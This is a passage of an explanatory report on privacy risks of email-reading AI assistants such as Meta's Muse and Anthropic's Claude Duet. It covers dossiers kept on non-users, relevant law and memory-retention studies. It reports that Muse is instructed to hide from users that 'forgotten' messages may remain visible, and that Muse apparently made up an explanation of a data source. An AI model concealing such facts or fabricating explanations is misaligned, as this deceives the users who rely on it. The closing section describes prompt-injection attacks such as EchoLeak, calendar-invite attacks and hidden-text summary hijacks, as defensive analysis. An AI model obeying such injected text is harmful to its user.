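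An assistant could avoid some of this if it recognized information shared in confidence. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios in which sharing one person's information would expose someone else. Six of the eight recognized more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. Sharing was never appropriate in these scenarios, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100% on that question. The models date from 2024, and today's assistants probably do better.

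### What Muse's instructions contain

In early October 2026, WIRED and TIME reported on the internal instructions Meta gives Muse. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that WIRED found an instruction to maintain a "page for every person in the user's life", updated about once an hour. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher quoted by WIRED, concluded that Meta wants to understand users' relationships with real people, and called this "pretty creepy".

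TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share and what they have quarrelled about, along with "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. They cover people who don't use Muse, and may include someone who has never written to the user but is mentioned in somebody else's message.

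If Ana used Muse, Muse's page about her friend could hold the pregnancy, the history of the friendship and any recent argument. The friend could also have pages in the Muse accounts of her sister and her boss, each with different facts. Meta says that one user's Muse can't read another's files, but all the pages are in Meta's cloud. If each of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by late October had pages on 30 others, there would be 300 million pages.

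TIME also found that Muse's instructions describe agents on many users' virtual machines as teaching each other "through shared lessons". Muse must first remove names and other identifying details. Some lessons are about when its nudges are most persuasive, and these probably expose nobody. A lesson drawn from an unusual family dispute would be harder to anonymize, because people who know the family might recognize the story without the names. TIME's report doesn't establish how reliably Muse removes identifying details.

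A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings. The company's replies were as follows.

- **On the pages about other people:** Muse remembers what matters most to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant.
- **On who gets the data:** Meta doesn't share it with its advertising system or with other users' Muse agents.
- **On the shared lessons:** Meta removes identifying details and uses the lessons to improve the product as a whole. It does not pass them directly from one virtual machine to another.
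- **On control:** each person decides how much access their Muse gets and can tell it to "forget" specific things it has learned.
- **On openness and encryption:** Meta wants users to be able to see the notes Muse writes while working out how to serve them. It still plans to offer the encryption that would lock out Meta itself.

These measures do protect Ana, but TIME reports that asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the message that contained it, and that Muse has instructions not to tell the user that the message may still be visible.

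The controls do much less for Ana's friend, because only the user has them. The friend can't see her page, correct it or ask Muse to forget it. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points out that she also has no way to opt out. Meta's phrase "information about others that you choose to share" also overstates what Ana chose, which was to connect a mailbox. Her friend was the one who chose to share the news, and she chose to share it with Ana.

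The instructions show what Meta wants Muse to do, but the actual pages may be thin or wrong. Both investigations were about Muse, so they aren't evidence that Google's, OpenAI's or Anthropic's assistants keep a page on each correspondent. Still, any assistant that picks out important messages needs some idea of who the senders are. In *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data*, Hutchinson (2026) similarly says that Muse needs more personal data than Meta's earlier apps because it gives advice on health, money and relationships.

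A few days before TIME's article, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, published its own criticism, Calli Schroeder's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*. Schroeder reports that many people wonder whether Muse is another way for Meta to gather as much personal data as possible, and her tone strongly suggests that she shares the suspicion. Meta's motives are hard to establish from outside, but her point about the word "agent" is easier to check. She says the word may suggest that the software reasons like a person or has a duty to act in its user's best interest, and that neither is true today. Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents usually owe their clients that duty. If Muse has no such duty to Ana, it has none to her friend, who doesn't use it.

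### The spam filter and the secretary

Supporters of these assistants can fairly answer that software has read everyone's mail for decades. Mail providers check each message for spam and viruses, sort it and index it for search. Filters probably scanned the friend's email both when it was sent and when it arrived, and few people would call that a betrayal. People have also long employed secretaries to open their letters, and correspondents don't expect to be asked first.

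In 2013, Google defended a lawsuit over its practice of scanning Gmail messages to target advertising. Some of the people suing had never used Gmail. Google argued that people who email a Gmail user can't be surprised that Google processes their messages, just as someone who writes to a business colleague can't be surprised when the colleague's assistant opens the letter. Judge Lucy Koh let the main claims proceed. She did not accept that people consent to having their messages intercepted for any purpose by writing to a Gmail user. She later refused to let the case continue as a class action, so it never produced a final ruling on the scanning. In 2017, Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages to personalize advertising.

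The comparison holds for much of what a brief does. People may use tools to handle the mail they receive, and a sender can't reasonably insist that Ana find her hospital appointment without help. An assistant that reads the six messages, tells Ana about the clash on Tuesday and discards the text does something close to what search already does. It is better than a secretary in one respect, because it won't meet the friend socially and mention her news.

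The argument that software already processes email fails when the assistant starts keeping notes on people. Nissenbaum has answered a similar argument, that putting court records online changed nothing because anyone could already read them at a courthouse. She recommends comparing all five parameters of the information flow before and after a change. A spam filter decides what to do with a message, and a search index finds a message when Ana asks for it. Muse writes descriptions of people, updates them hourly, and can use them for purposes nobody had in mind when the messages were written.

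The comparison with a secretary is even weaker. People expect a secretary to see a letter to a company director, but not a letter to a friend. A secretary can also understand "please keep this to yourself" as an obligation and be fired for ignoring it. A secretary normally works for one employer, whereas Muse is more like a secretary from an agency that serves millions of homes, keeps the files in its own building and learns from all of them. Many people would want to know that such an agency was involved before they wrote.

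### What the law gives correspondents

Ana herself probably faces little legal risk under European data protection law. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a person who handles data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the regulation, gives private correspondence and address books as examples.

The same recital also says that the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for such activities. OpenAI, which offers Dots in the European Economic Area, therefore can't simply rely on Ana's exemption. Its duties to her friend depend on its role. A company that only follows Ana's instructions is a "processor", with fairly limited duties such as keeping the data secure. A company that decides why and how to use the data is a "controller". It needs its own legal basis, and it must normally inform people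 whose data it got from somebody else, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Listing Ana's appointments looks like processing on her behalf. Drawing lessons to improve the product for everyone seems to serve the company's own purposes, so if Meta brought Muse to Europe in its present form, it would have trouble claiming to be only a processor.

The pregnancy is health data, so a controller would generally need the friend's own explicit consent. If read literally, this requirement would make it very hard for any company to offer an assistant that reads private mail and decides what to do with it. One objection to the literal reading is that ordinary webmail also contains health data about people other than the user, and regulators haven't shut it down. A court would probably try to distinguish storing mail for a user from drawing conclusions about the people in it,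 but where it would draw the line is uncertain.

Ana can also lose her exemption. It covers only activities with no connection to professional or commercial life, and the EU's Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court held that the exemption did not cover a man's home security camera because it also filmed the street. A European café owner who used a product like Claude Duet to sort messages from job candidates would be a controller, with duties to each candidate.

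Separate rules protect the confidentiality of communications. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit outsiders from intercepting or storing messages without the consent of the "users concerned". The plural suggests that both the friend and Ana would have to agree. But the rule is aimed mainly at messages in transit, and an assistant reads them after they arrive, so it may not apply.

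Even when the sender and recipient of an email both consent to its analysis, the people it mentions may not have. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who emails Bob a detailed message about Carol. Alice and Bob have agreed to let their provider analyse their mail, but Carol has not. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises on new EU laws, recommended a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of people like Carol. The recommendation concerned a proposed ePrivacy regulation, which the European Commission said in 2025 it would withdraw.

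US law is less protective on this point. The federal wiretap statute generally allows interception when one party to a communication consents, so Ana's permission may be enough, although California and some other states require everyone's consent. A lawsuit over another Meta product may show how far courts will protect people who never signed up. On 31 August 2026, lawyers widened a class action over Meta's camera glasses to include bystanders who allege that wearers recorded them, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, an article by attorneys in Law360, says the case raises the question of whether privacy laws adequately address the risks to non-users. Correspondents would have a harder case than bystanders in one way, since they chose to send their words to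 the user.

### A doctor's or lawyer's mailbox

Some users are not free to share their mail. Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of norms that govern information in a particular setting. Whether the hospital's message about the scan may be shared depends on whose mailbox it is in. Ana may give it to anyone she likes, because medical secrecy exists to protect her. The clerk who sent it is bound by that secrecy, and connecting the hospital's mailbox to a consumer assistant would expose every patient in it.

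Confidentiality rules allow professionals to use outside companies under certain conditions. Under US health privacy law, a hospital may let a company handle patient information on its behalf only after signing a contract that binds the company to protect it. In Germany, doctors and lawyers who reveal a secret can face up to a year in prison, but since 2017 the law has let them involve service providers where the work requires it, provided they bind those providers to secrecy. The terms a consumer accepts at sign-up are unlikely to satisfy either rule.

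In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advises US lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a generative AI tool that learns from what it receives. The committee says a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A proactive assistant reads the whole mailbox, so a lawyer with 80 clients would need informed consent from all of them before connecting one that learns this way. If a client refused, the lawyer would have to keep the assistant from reading that client's mail.

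Limiting the assistant to headers wouldn't solve the problem, because a divorce lawyer's list of senders shows who is thinking about a divorce.

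## What the assistant infers, remembers and passes on

An assistant that reads Ana's mail can reveal her secrets without quoting her messages. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) describes four channels through which a personalized system can leak information: what it accesses, what it infers, what its behaviour shows to other people, and what emerges only when somebody combines many small disclosures.

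Ana's scan could leak in all of these ways. The assistant might read the hospital's message while looking for something else, infer that she is ill, and tell a colleague why she can't come to a meeting. Over several months, the colleague might also work out what is happening from the pattern of the assistant's polite refusals, without being told.

Salha-Galvan and Xu report no experiments of their own. They argue that every component can pass its own privacy test while the whole system still leaks. For example, a company could truthfully tell Ana that its model never memorized her mail in training, but she still wouldn't know what the assistant will write to her colleague tomorrow.

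### What it accesses and hands to other services

An assistant can fetch more data than a task needs, or send data to a service without the user seeing it happen. In Salha-Galvan and Xu's examples, an assistant choosing a restaurant looks up medical information to allow for allergies, and a shopping agent passes the user's home address to an outside tool. The address never appears in the agent's answer, so reading the answer wouldn't reveal the leak.

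Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes a setting that organizations can use to stop Claude from reading email and files with certain Microsoft sensitivity labels, though only "on a best-effort basis". The setting doesn't cover unlabelled messages, and Ana's hospital and her friend don't label theirs.

A more ambitious defence follows each piece of data wherever it goes. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that sits between an assistant and the services it uses. The paper's running example is a user who asks an assistant to check in for a flight.

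The model writes a short plan that refers to the user's private details by name, such as "passport number", without seeing the number. GAAP carries out the plan, fetching the number from a private store and attaching a label that stays on anything derived from the number. Before each call to an outside service, GAAP determines who would receive the data. An email, for instance, reaches both the mail provider and the recipient. If the user has already allowed that party to have that item, the call goes ahead. Otherwise GAAP pauses the call, asks the user, and normally saves the answer for next time.

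GAAP also logs what it has disclosed. Suppose the user later wants to send the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because the log shows that the airline has the passport number, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it might contain the number, a risk many people would overlook, and asks the user before sending it.

These checks follow fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data, including some attacks that succeeded against other leading systems. GAAP also lowered the share of tasks the assistant completed by up to 10%.

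GAAP suits a flight check-in better than a morning brief. A passport number is a separate item that a plan can use without the model seeing it, but a model has to read an email to judge whether it matters. GAAP counts the model's provider as an outside party, so Ana would have to let the provider receive the text of her mail. GAAP then attaches the labels of everything the model has read to every later step of the task. If the assistant read 200 emails before accepting an invitation, GAAP would have to treat the acceptance as a possible disclosure of all 200. Ana would probably end up approving such requests in bulk, which defeats the purpose of asking her.

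GAAP isn't meant to protect private details that a user types into a request. It also wouldn't stop an assistant from deleting the tax letter, which is outside its aims because deleting a letter discloses nothing.

### Keeping the company out

Ana may also want to keep her mail from the company that runs the assistant. The simplest way is to run the model on her own phone or computer, so the text never reaches the company's servers.

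The main drawback of running the assistant on a phone is lower accuracy, because a phone can't run the largest models. Apple has used small models on its devices since 2024 for tasks such as summarizing notifications. In January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news apps after BBC readers received one falsely claiming that a murder suspect had shot himself. Phones and small models have both improved since then, but a brief is harder to write than a headline. Ana's brief requires a model that can detect a clash between a rescheduled scan and a new meeting. A phone also has to be switched on to check mail overnight. Anything the assistant sends to a shop or a colleague still leaves the device.

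The alternative is to process the data on the company's computers without letting the company read it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the way to a server, but the model needs readable text, so the data has to be decrypted there. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts it only inside a sealed area that the server's operator can't inspect. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running in that area. Apple and Google have built cloud systems for AI with this aim, and Meta has used a system of its own since 2025 to summarize WhatsApp messages.

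Muse doesn't yet give its users this protection. The version in which only the user holds the key was still a plan in October 2026. The protection is harder to provide for Muse than for a WhatsApp summary, which a user requests while holding the phone. Muse works for hours while its user is asleep and updates its notes every hour, so the sealed area would need some way to use the key without the user there.

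For now, Muse's users rely on Meta's internal rules. Gear Live (2026) points out that Meta runs Sentinel, which checks and approves what Muse sends out, on its own server and also writes the audit trail. As a separate system, Sentinel can still catch Muse's mistakes even though Meta runs both, but it can't protect Ana from a decision by Meta itself.

Neither approach controls what the assistant does with the mail after reading it. Stanley and colleagues note that hiding data from whoever runs the model doesn't stop an agent from sending that data to an outside service by mistake. For example, an assistant on perfectly sealed hardware could still email Ana's scan results to the wrong person.

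### What it infers

In September 2026, Emma Roth of The Verge connected her Gmail and Amazon accounts to Muse, Meta's AI assistant. According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026), Muse named the state where she was visiting her family, although she hadn't told Muse where she was. Muse's response cited the shipping address on an Amazon order as the source.

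A shipping address other than the user's own and an email about a family visit are each ordinary, but anyone who has both can work out where the relatives live. Muse mentioned only the state, but a shipping address normally includes the street and house number. Roth's relatives hadn't connected anything to Muse.

Muse also produced a list of Roth's interests, including CrossFit and Labrador retrievers, that was much more specific than the ad topics Instagram showed her. She wrote of the "unnerving amount of information it autonomously gleaned about me". Muse itself generated the explanations of where the information came from, and Reece concluded that it had made one up in the case of Jason Aten's text messages. The explanations are therefore weaker evidence than the fact that Muse had the information.

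An assistant could make the same kind of inference from Ana's inbox. The card that pays for her insurance has stopped working, she hasn't answered the tax office for three weeks, and someone has sent her an urgent invoice. Each message reveals little about her on its own, but an assistant that combines them could reasonably conclude that she is in financial trouble. It would be wrong, because the card has merely expired, the tax office's letter got buried, and the invoice is fake.

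If the assistant saves "money is tight" in its persistent memory, the note could remain there long after Ana has dealt with all three messages. The assistant might then steer her towards cheaper insurance with worse cover, or towards a loan. A company that takes a cut of its users' purchases, as Meta plans to do with Muse, could profit from such a note without showing it to an advertiser.

An assistant can't rank anything without inference, so banning it would make little sense. Salha-Galvan and Xu accept this. They consider an inference a privacy problem when it is sensitive and goes beyond what the task needs or the user would expect, especially if the system keeps it or uses it elsewhere. By that test, the assistant may infer on Monday that the insurance is urgent, but it doesn't need to keep a judgment about Ana's finances.

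Existing defences do little about this channel. GAAP's labels trace a conclusion to certain emails, but don't show whether it is true or whether the assistant should have drawn it. Running the model on Ana's phone would keep the company from learning the conclusion, but the assistant could still use it in her brief. Letting Ana see and correct the assistant's notes would help more, provided she can see all of them.

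### What its messages reveal

Ana can't attend the meeting on Tuesday, so her assistant drafts a reply to her colleague. It could truthfully say that she is unavailable, that she has a medical appointment, or that she is having a hospital scan, but her colleague only needs to know that she is unavailable.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, studied how much of this kind of detail people will accept. In August 2025 they recruited 169 people in the US and used 60 hypothetical situations in which somebody shares private information. Each situation had nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. In one situation, a survivor of domestic violence appears either as "a friend of mine" who is settling into a healthier routine, or as Emily, who jogs in the park every morning and has been to a meeting at a named support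 centre. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person concerned. Some imagined a human sending the message, and others an AI assistant sending it automatically.

Having an AI send messages made no significant difference to how much people accepted overall, but it made them less tolerant of names and other identifying details. Recipients' acceptance of fully identifying messages fell most, by 28 to 30 percentage points, when the sender was sharing their own information. It fell by 13 to 15 points when the message was about somebody else. Recipients also became more willing to accept detailed but anonymous messages about others.

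The participants often disagreed. When two people judged the same messages in the same role and with the same kind of sender, their answers matched 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The researchers chose situations that break privacy norms, so people may agree more about everyday mail. Still, an assistant that applied the average person's limits to Ana would often get hers wrong.

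Anthropic's Duet addresses this channel with a classifier, a separate model trained to recognize sensitive information in outgoing messages. An assistant that reads email and sends messages is, as Anthropic puts it, "constantly deciding where information should go". Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, describes its rules:

- **Never shared, even if the user asks:** passwords and other credentials, full card and bank account numbers, and government identification numbers.
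- **Shared only with explicit consent:** other private information, including health and financial details. An instruction to send the information can count as consent.

If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. The check also covers files that Duet uploads through its browser. Anthropic acknowledges that during the preview the classifier may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. Pogorelec's article gives no error rates.

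The strict tier should work fairly well for card numbers, because they have a recognizable format wherever they appear. Health information is harder. If Ana tells Duet to explain to her colleague why she can't come, it isn't obvious whether she has consented to any mention of the scan. Some messages also reveal a fact without stating it. If the assistant books a restaurant and asks for an alcohol-free menu and no soft cheese for Ana's friend, an experienced waiter would guess that the friend is pregnant.

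### What builds up over time

Suppose the scan leads to treatment every third Tuesday. Each time, the assistant declines the colleague's meeting, saying only that Ana is unavailable. After four or five of these replies, the colleague may well suspect the reason. A classifier that checks one message at a time would flag none of them.

The CIMemories benchmark, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues released in November 2025, tests whether models share remembered personal facts only where appropriate. It gives a model a memory of more than 100 facts about an invented user, then asks it to do tasks such as writing a message to somebody. Each fact is necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others, so a model can't do well by sharing everything or nothing. The worst model revealed up to 69% of facts in the wrong setting.

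GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran the same requests five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different attempts. Instructions to respect privacy didn't solve the problem, since models tended to respond by withholding too much. GPT-5 is more than a year old and its successors may do better, but even a small error rate adds up for any assistant that sends ten messages a day, since it will send 40 in four days.

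The facts have to be in memory before they can leak. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what five commercial products store: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In June and July 2026, the researchers set up free accounts for two invented people, each with 83 personal facts on subjects such as family, health, money and drug use. They made the facts unusual so that the products would be unlikely to guess them. The facts came up in conversations about everyday tasks, and the products were never asked to remember them.

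The researchers then deleted the chats but left the products' long-term memory in place. They asked each product about each fact and compared its answers with the memory list it shows users. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Product | Facts in the memory list | Facts recalled when asked | Answers that revealed a fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 27% |
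| Gemini | None | 30% | 0% |
| Copilot | None | 35% | 24% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | Under 1% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 13% |

On average, the share of facts the products recalled was 21 percentage points higher than the share their lists showed. Ana might check her list, find nothing about the scan and reasonably conclude that the assistant has no record of it. She also can't individually delete an entry she can't see, so her only option is to wipe everything.

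Even full deletion didn't work reliably. Afterward, ChatGPT still revealed one invented user's ulcerative colitis and estrangement from their parents. Gemini's 0% applies only to direct questions after ordinary chats. When the researchers used trickier prompts, Gemini and the other four all revealed some facts.

The finding that a user can press delete and still get the information back two days later is much firmer than the exact percentages. The experiment used only two invented people, and Copilot's figure fell from 24% to 2% in a second version, although it had stored more facts to begin with. A test after 48 hours also can't show that anything is permanent, because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to remove deleted chats from its systems.

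In that second version, the invented users pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with it. The phrases were part of the pasted text, but several products treated them as requests from the user. By the researchers' broadest count, the share of facts stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Claude had stored no email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiers after ordinary chats, but stored half of them in this version.

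This weakness matters for an assistant that reads mail because people often write "please remember" in emails. If the hospital asked Ana to remember to mention her kidney condition at the scan, an assistant with the same weakness might store the condition permanently. Jarin and colleagues tested text pasted into chatbots, though, and a product built to read mailboxes may handle such phrases differently.

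They also tested whether stored facts could reach other people. Gemini was the only product that would send email by itself during the tests. With all its memory switched on and prompts designed to draw the facts out, it put the requested fact into an email 32% of the time. It leaked 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a home address and treatment after a miscarriage. Because of those prompts, the results show what Gemini could be made to disclose more than what it would disclose in normal use.

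The researchers recommend that products tell users when they store something, ask for consent before keeping sensitive facts, and ensure that deleted information can no longer affect any answer or action. Asking for consent looks the most useful of these for Ana, since it would let her stop "money is tight" from becoming a permanent note, but it would also interrupt her often. An expiry date would interrupt her less, and most of the information a brief needs about a scan is useless a week after it.

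None of this would stop the colleague from noticing the Tuesdays. The assistant could help only by checking its earlier replies to the same person before writing a new one. To do that, it needs a record of what it has told each person, so protecting Ana's privacy here means keeping more data about her.

### Screens, employers and courts

A brief can also expose Ana's private information when the model has made no mistakes. If her phone is lying on the table during a meeting, other people may see a notification that says "Your scan is now tomorrow at 10." Recent iPhones hide notification text by default until they recognize the owner's face, but some people turn this off, and a watch or car display may show the text anyway. A family tablet signed in to Ana's account could show her partner a reminder about a surprise party. Jarin and colleagues warn that when people share an account, the next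 user may be able to retrieve a previous user's information even after it has been deleted.

An assistant could avoid most of this by sending a vague notification, such as "Tuesday morning has changed", and showing the details only after Ana unlocks the phone, which would take her a few seconds.

The app that delivers the brief also affects who can read it. OpenAI's Dots can work through Slack and Microsoft Teams, which many people use on an employer's account. If Ana received her brief through such an account, the line about her scan would be stored in a system that her employer runs. Employers can often export these messages for legal or disciplinary purposes.

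EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic is excluding employers' Team and Enterprise accounts from Duet for now. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a misuse-detection system for its business products that stores data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. This gives a hospital or a bank more privacy because Anthropic doesn't hold its records. But an employee may care more about hiding a medical scan from her manager than from an AI company, and under this system her employer controls the data.

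Courts can also obtain stored records, and can require a company to keep records that users have deleted. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. Most of those users had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI was no longer required to preserve new chats after that September.

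Ana's emails could be sought through legal demands before she had an assistant. The assistant adds a set of conclusions about her, with names and dates, that can be read without searching ten years of mail. In a divorce, a page headed "tensions" would be more useful to the other side's lawyers than 40,000 emails, and a note that her money is tight could be used against her even though it is wrong. US law generally stops email providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants. It is less clear whether this protection covers an assistant's notes about its user.

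If the notes are only on Ana's phone, or only she has the key, the company can't hand over a readable copy. The lawyers could still ask the court to order Ana to produce the notes herself.

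## Messages written to mislead the assistant

An assistant can leak Ana's secrets by accident, but some people will also try to steal them. Anyone who knows her address can send her an email or a calendar invitation, and the assistant will read it before advising her on what to do that day.

A hostile message can make the assistant send private data to the attacker or take an action Ana doesn't want. It can also corrupt the assistant's advice, so that a scam appears in her brief as a priority. Even an assistant that can only read her messages, and can't send or change anything, is exposed to this second risk.

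### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A language model receives the company's instructions, Ana's preferences and the morning's mail as one long text. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to prioritize the company's instructions. But this training sometimes fails, and nothing in the model enforces the priority.

The assistant has to find commands in emails, so teaching the model to ignore them all wouldn't work. When the tax office writes "Reply within 30 days", the model must report the instruction to Ana without treating it as an order to itself. Only the meaning of the text distinguishes a command meant for Ana from one meant for the model.

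The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate some older attacks on databases. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar view from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Both regard written instructions to a model as suggestions and recommend denying the model access by default.

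Proactive reading makes the weakness easier to exploit. Ordinary phishing works only if somebody opens a message and clicks, but an attack on an assistant that processes incoming mail by itself needs no click, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out. With a chatbot, the attacker usually has to wait for the user to ask a relevant question. A proactive assistant looks for whatever matters that day, so every new message is relevant. An email that arrives at 3 a.m. can change the brief Ana's assistant writes at 5 a.m., even if she never opens the email.

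The effect can also outlast the email if the assistant saves a false claim in its persistent memory.

### Stolen data and unwanted actions

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email could draw private data out of Copilot, despite a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch such messages. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that the victim didn't have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a business question later. Copilot would then fetch the hostile email along with the documents it needed to answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft told customers nobody had exploited the flaw and they didn't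 need to do anything.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", saw EchoLeak as another case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. *Agentic Email*, an article on Martin Fowler's software site, observes that direct access to an email account provides all three. It adds that many services reset passwords by email, so an attacker who controls the assistant might take over Ana's other accounts.

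Calendar invitations can carry the same kind of attack. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants. The results listed on the researchers' website include deleting calendar events, leaking emails through the browser, and opening the windows and starting the boiler in a victim's apartment. The browser leak matters for Ana because an assistant without permission to send mail could still leak her emails this way.

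These attacks took effect when the user asked Gemini for help, according to The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt*. Google responded by requiring more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injected instructions (quoted in Evoke Security, 2025). Google called the techniques "theoretical", although they had been used to open a window.

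### How a scam becomes a priority

Google's CC listed upcoming bills and deadlines in its morning email, as The Decoder's *Google launches new AI agent to help plan your day* noted, and any useful brief has to do the same. A fraudster can easily imitate the features that make a bill worth listing, because a fake invoice also gives a sum, a date and a reason to hurry.

Suppose Ana receives a fake invoice by email. If she opened it herself, she might notice that the sender's address was odd and that she had never heard of the company. If her assistant instead condenses it to "Overdue invoice: pay today to avoid a late fee" and lists it just below her car insurance bill, which really is urgent, she sees neither clue, and the demand reaches her through software she trusts.

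The security firm Permiso found that text in an email could make Copilot add fake security alerts to its summary, according to *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026). Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at Permiso, said that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". Outlook's summary button sometimes detected the attack and refused to write a summary, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to repeat the attacker's text. Permiso's findings don't indicate that criminals were widely using the technique. Microsoft fixed a Copilot flaw of this general type in March 2026, and the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists no known exploitation.

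Hidden text in an email can make an assistant's summary false without any sign of a problem in the summary. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a test at the security firm Forcepoint in August 2026. He gave a simple email summarizer two messages that looked virtually identical to a human reader, but one contained extra text that only the model could see. All ten summaries of that message gave a false date and an invoice total of €46,200, more than five times the real amount. They also left out the real deadline, and none mentioned any contradiction.

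Gibney tested one message on one small model with no protections, so his result of ten out of ten doesn't show how often such a message would work on Muse or Duet. But the missing deadline shows that an attacker can make an assistant leave out a real item as well as include a false one. A message could in principle make Ana's assistant list the fake invoice and leave out her bank's fraud warning.

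Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI assistants in real emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the AI summarizing it to add a fake priority action that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that targeted the reader and the assistant in the same message, but it didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

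Another firm, Sublime Security, observed a closer match to Ana's invoice on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for around $88,000, typically addressed to financial controllers, that carried text meant for email-reading agents. The visible part used traditional invoice-fraud methods, including impersonated executives, an invented reply chain and an expiring 10% discount. Both reports document what the attackers sent, but neither shows that any assistant was misled.

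Requiring the user's approval gives less protection here than it seems to. If the assistant fills in the payment and asks Ana to confirm it, the request will probably repeat the false description from the brief. Ana then approves the payment because she believes the assistant has already looked at the invoice.

### Lies that contain no instructions

The fake invoice sent to Ana could reach the top of her brief even if it contained no hidden text, because the model can follow its real instructions perfectly and still treat a false message as true.

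In September 2026, Forcepoint researchers put forged content into an email thread and found that it could alter the AI's summary without hidden text or anything resembling a command, according to *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026). If the forged content described an agreed payment, someone who took part in the real conversation might remember that nobody had agreed to it, but an assistant that treats the thread as a record of what happened has no such memory to check it against.

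AI agents can sometimes be far easier to fool than people, according to TechRepublic's *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?*, which gives the example of a demand to buy $2,000 of gift cards. People can also be fooled. Australia's national cyber security agency says criminals often target small businesses because their payment approvals rely more on trust and email than on independent checks (advice summarized in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*).

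Software that looks for injected instructions can't catch a plain lie that contains none. The assistant needs evidence about whether the claim is true, such as whether Ana has paid this company before, whether she paid into the same bank account, and whether she ordered anything from it. An assistant might well check these things better than a hurried person, because it can search years of mail in seconds.

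The brief's wording can also mislead. "Invoice due today" presents the sender's claim as the assistant's own, while "A sender you have never dealt with says you owe money" is accurate even if the invoice is fake. Before paying, Ana should also check outside the mailbox, for instance by calling the number on an old bill, because an attacker can forge a confirmation email as easily as the invoice.

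### What each defence does

Training makes the model less likely to obey instructions injected into the text it reads. Anthropic puts such instructions into simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them. It also employs people to look for new attacks, because humans still find more inventive ones than automated systems do.

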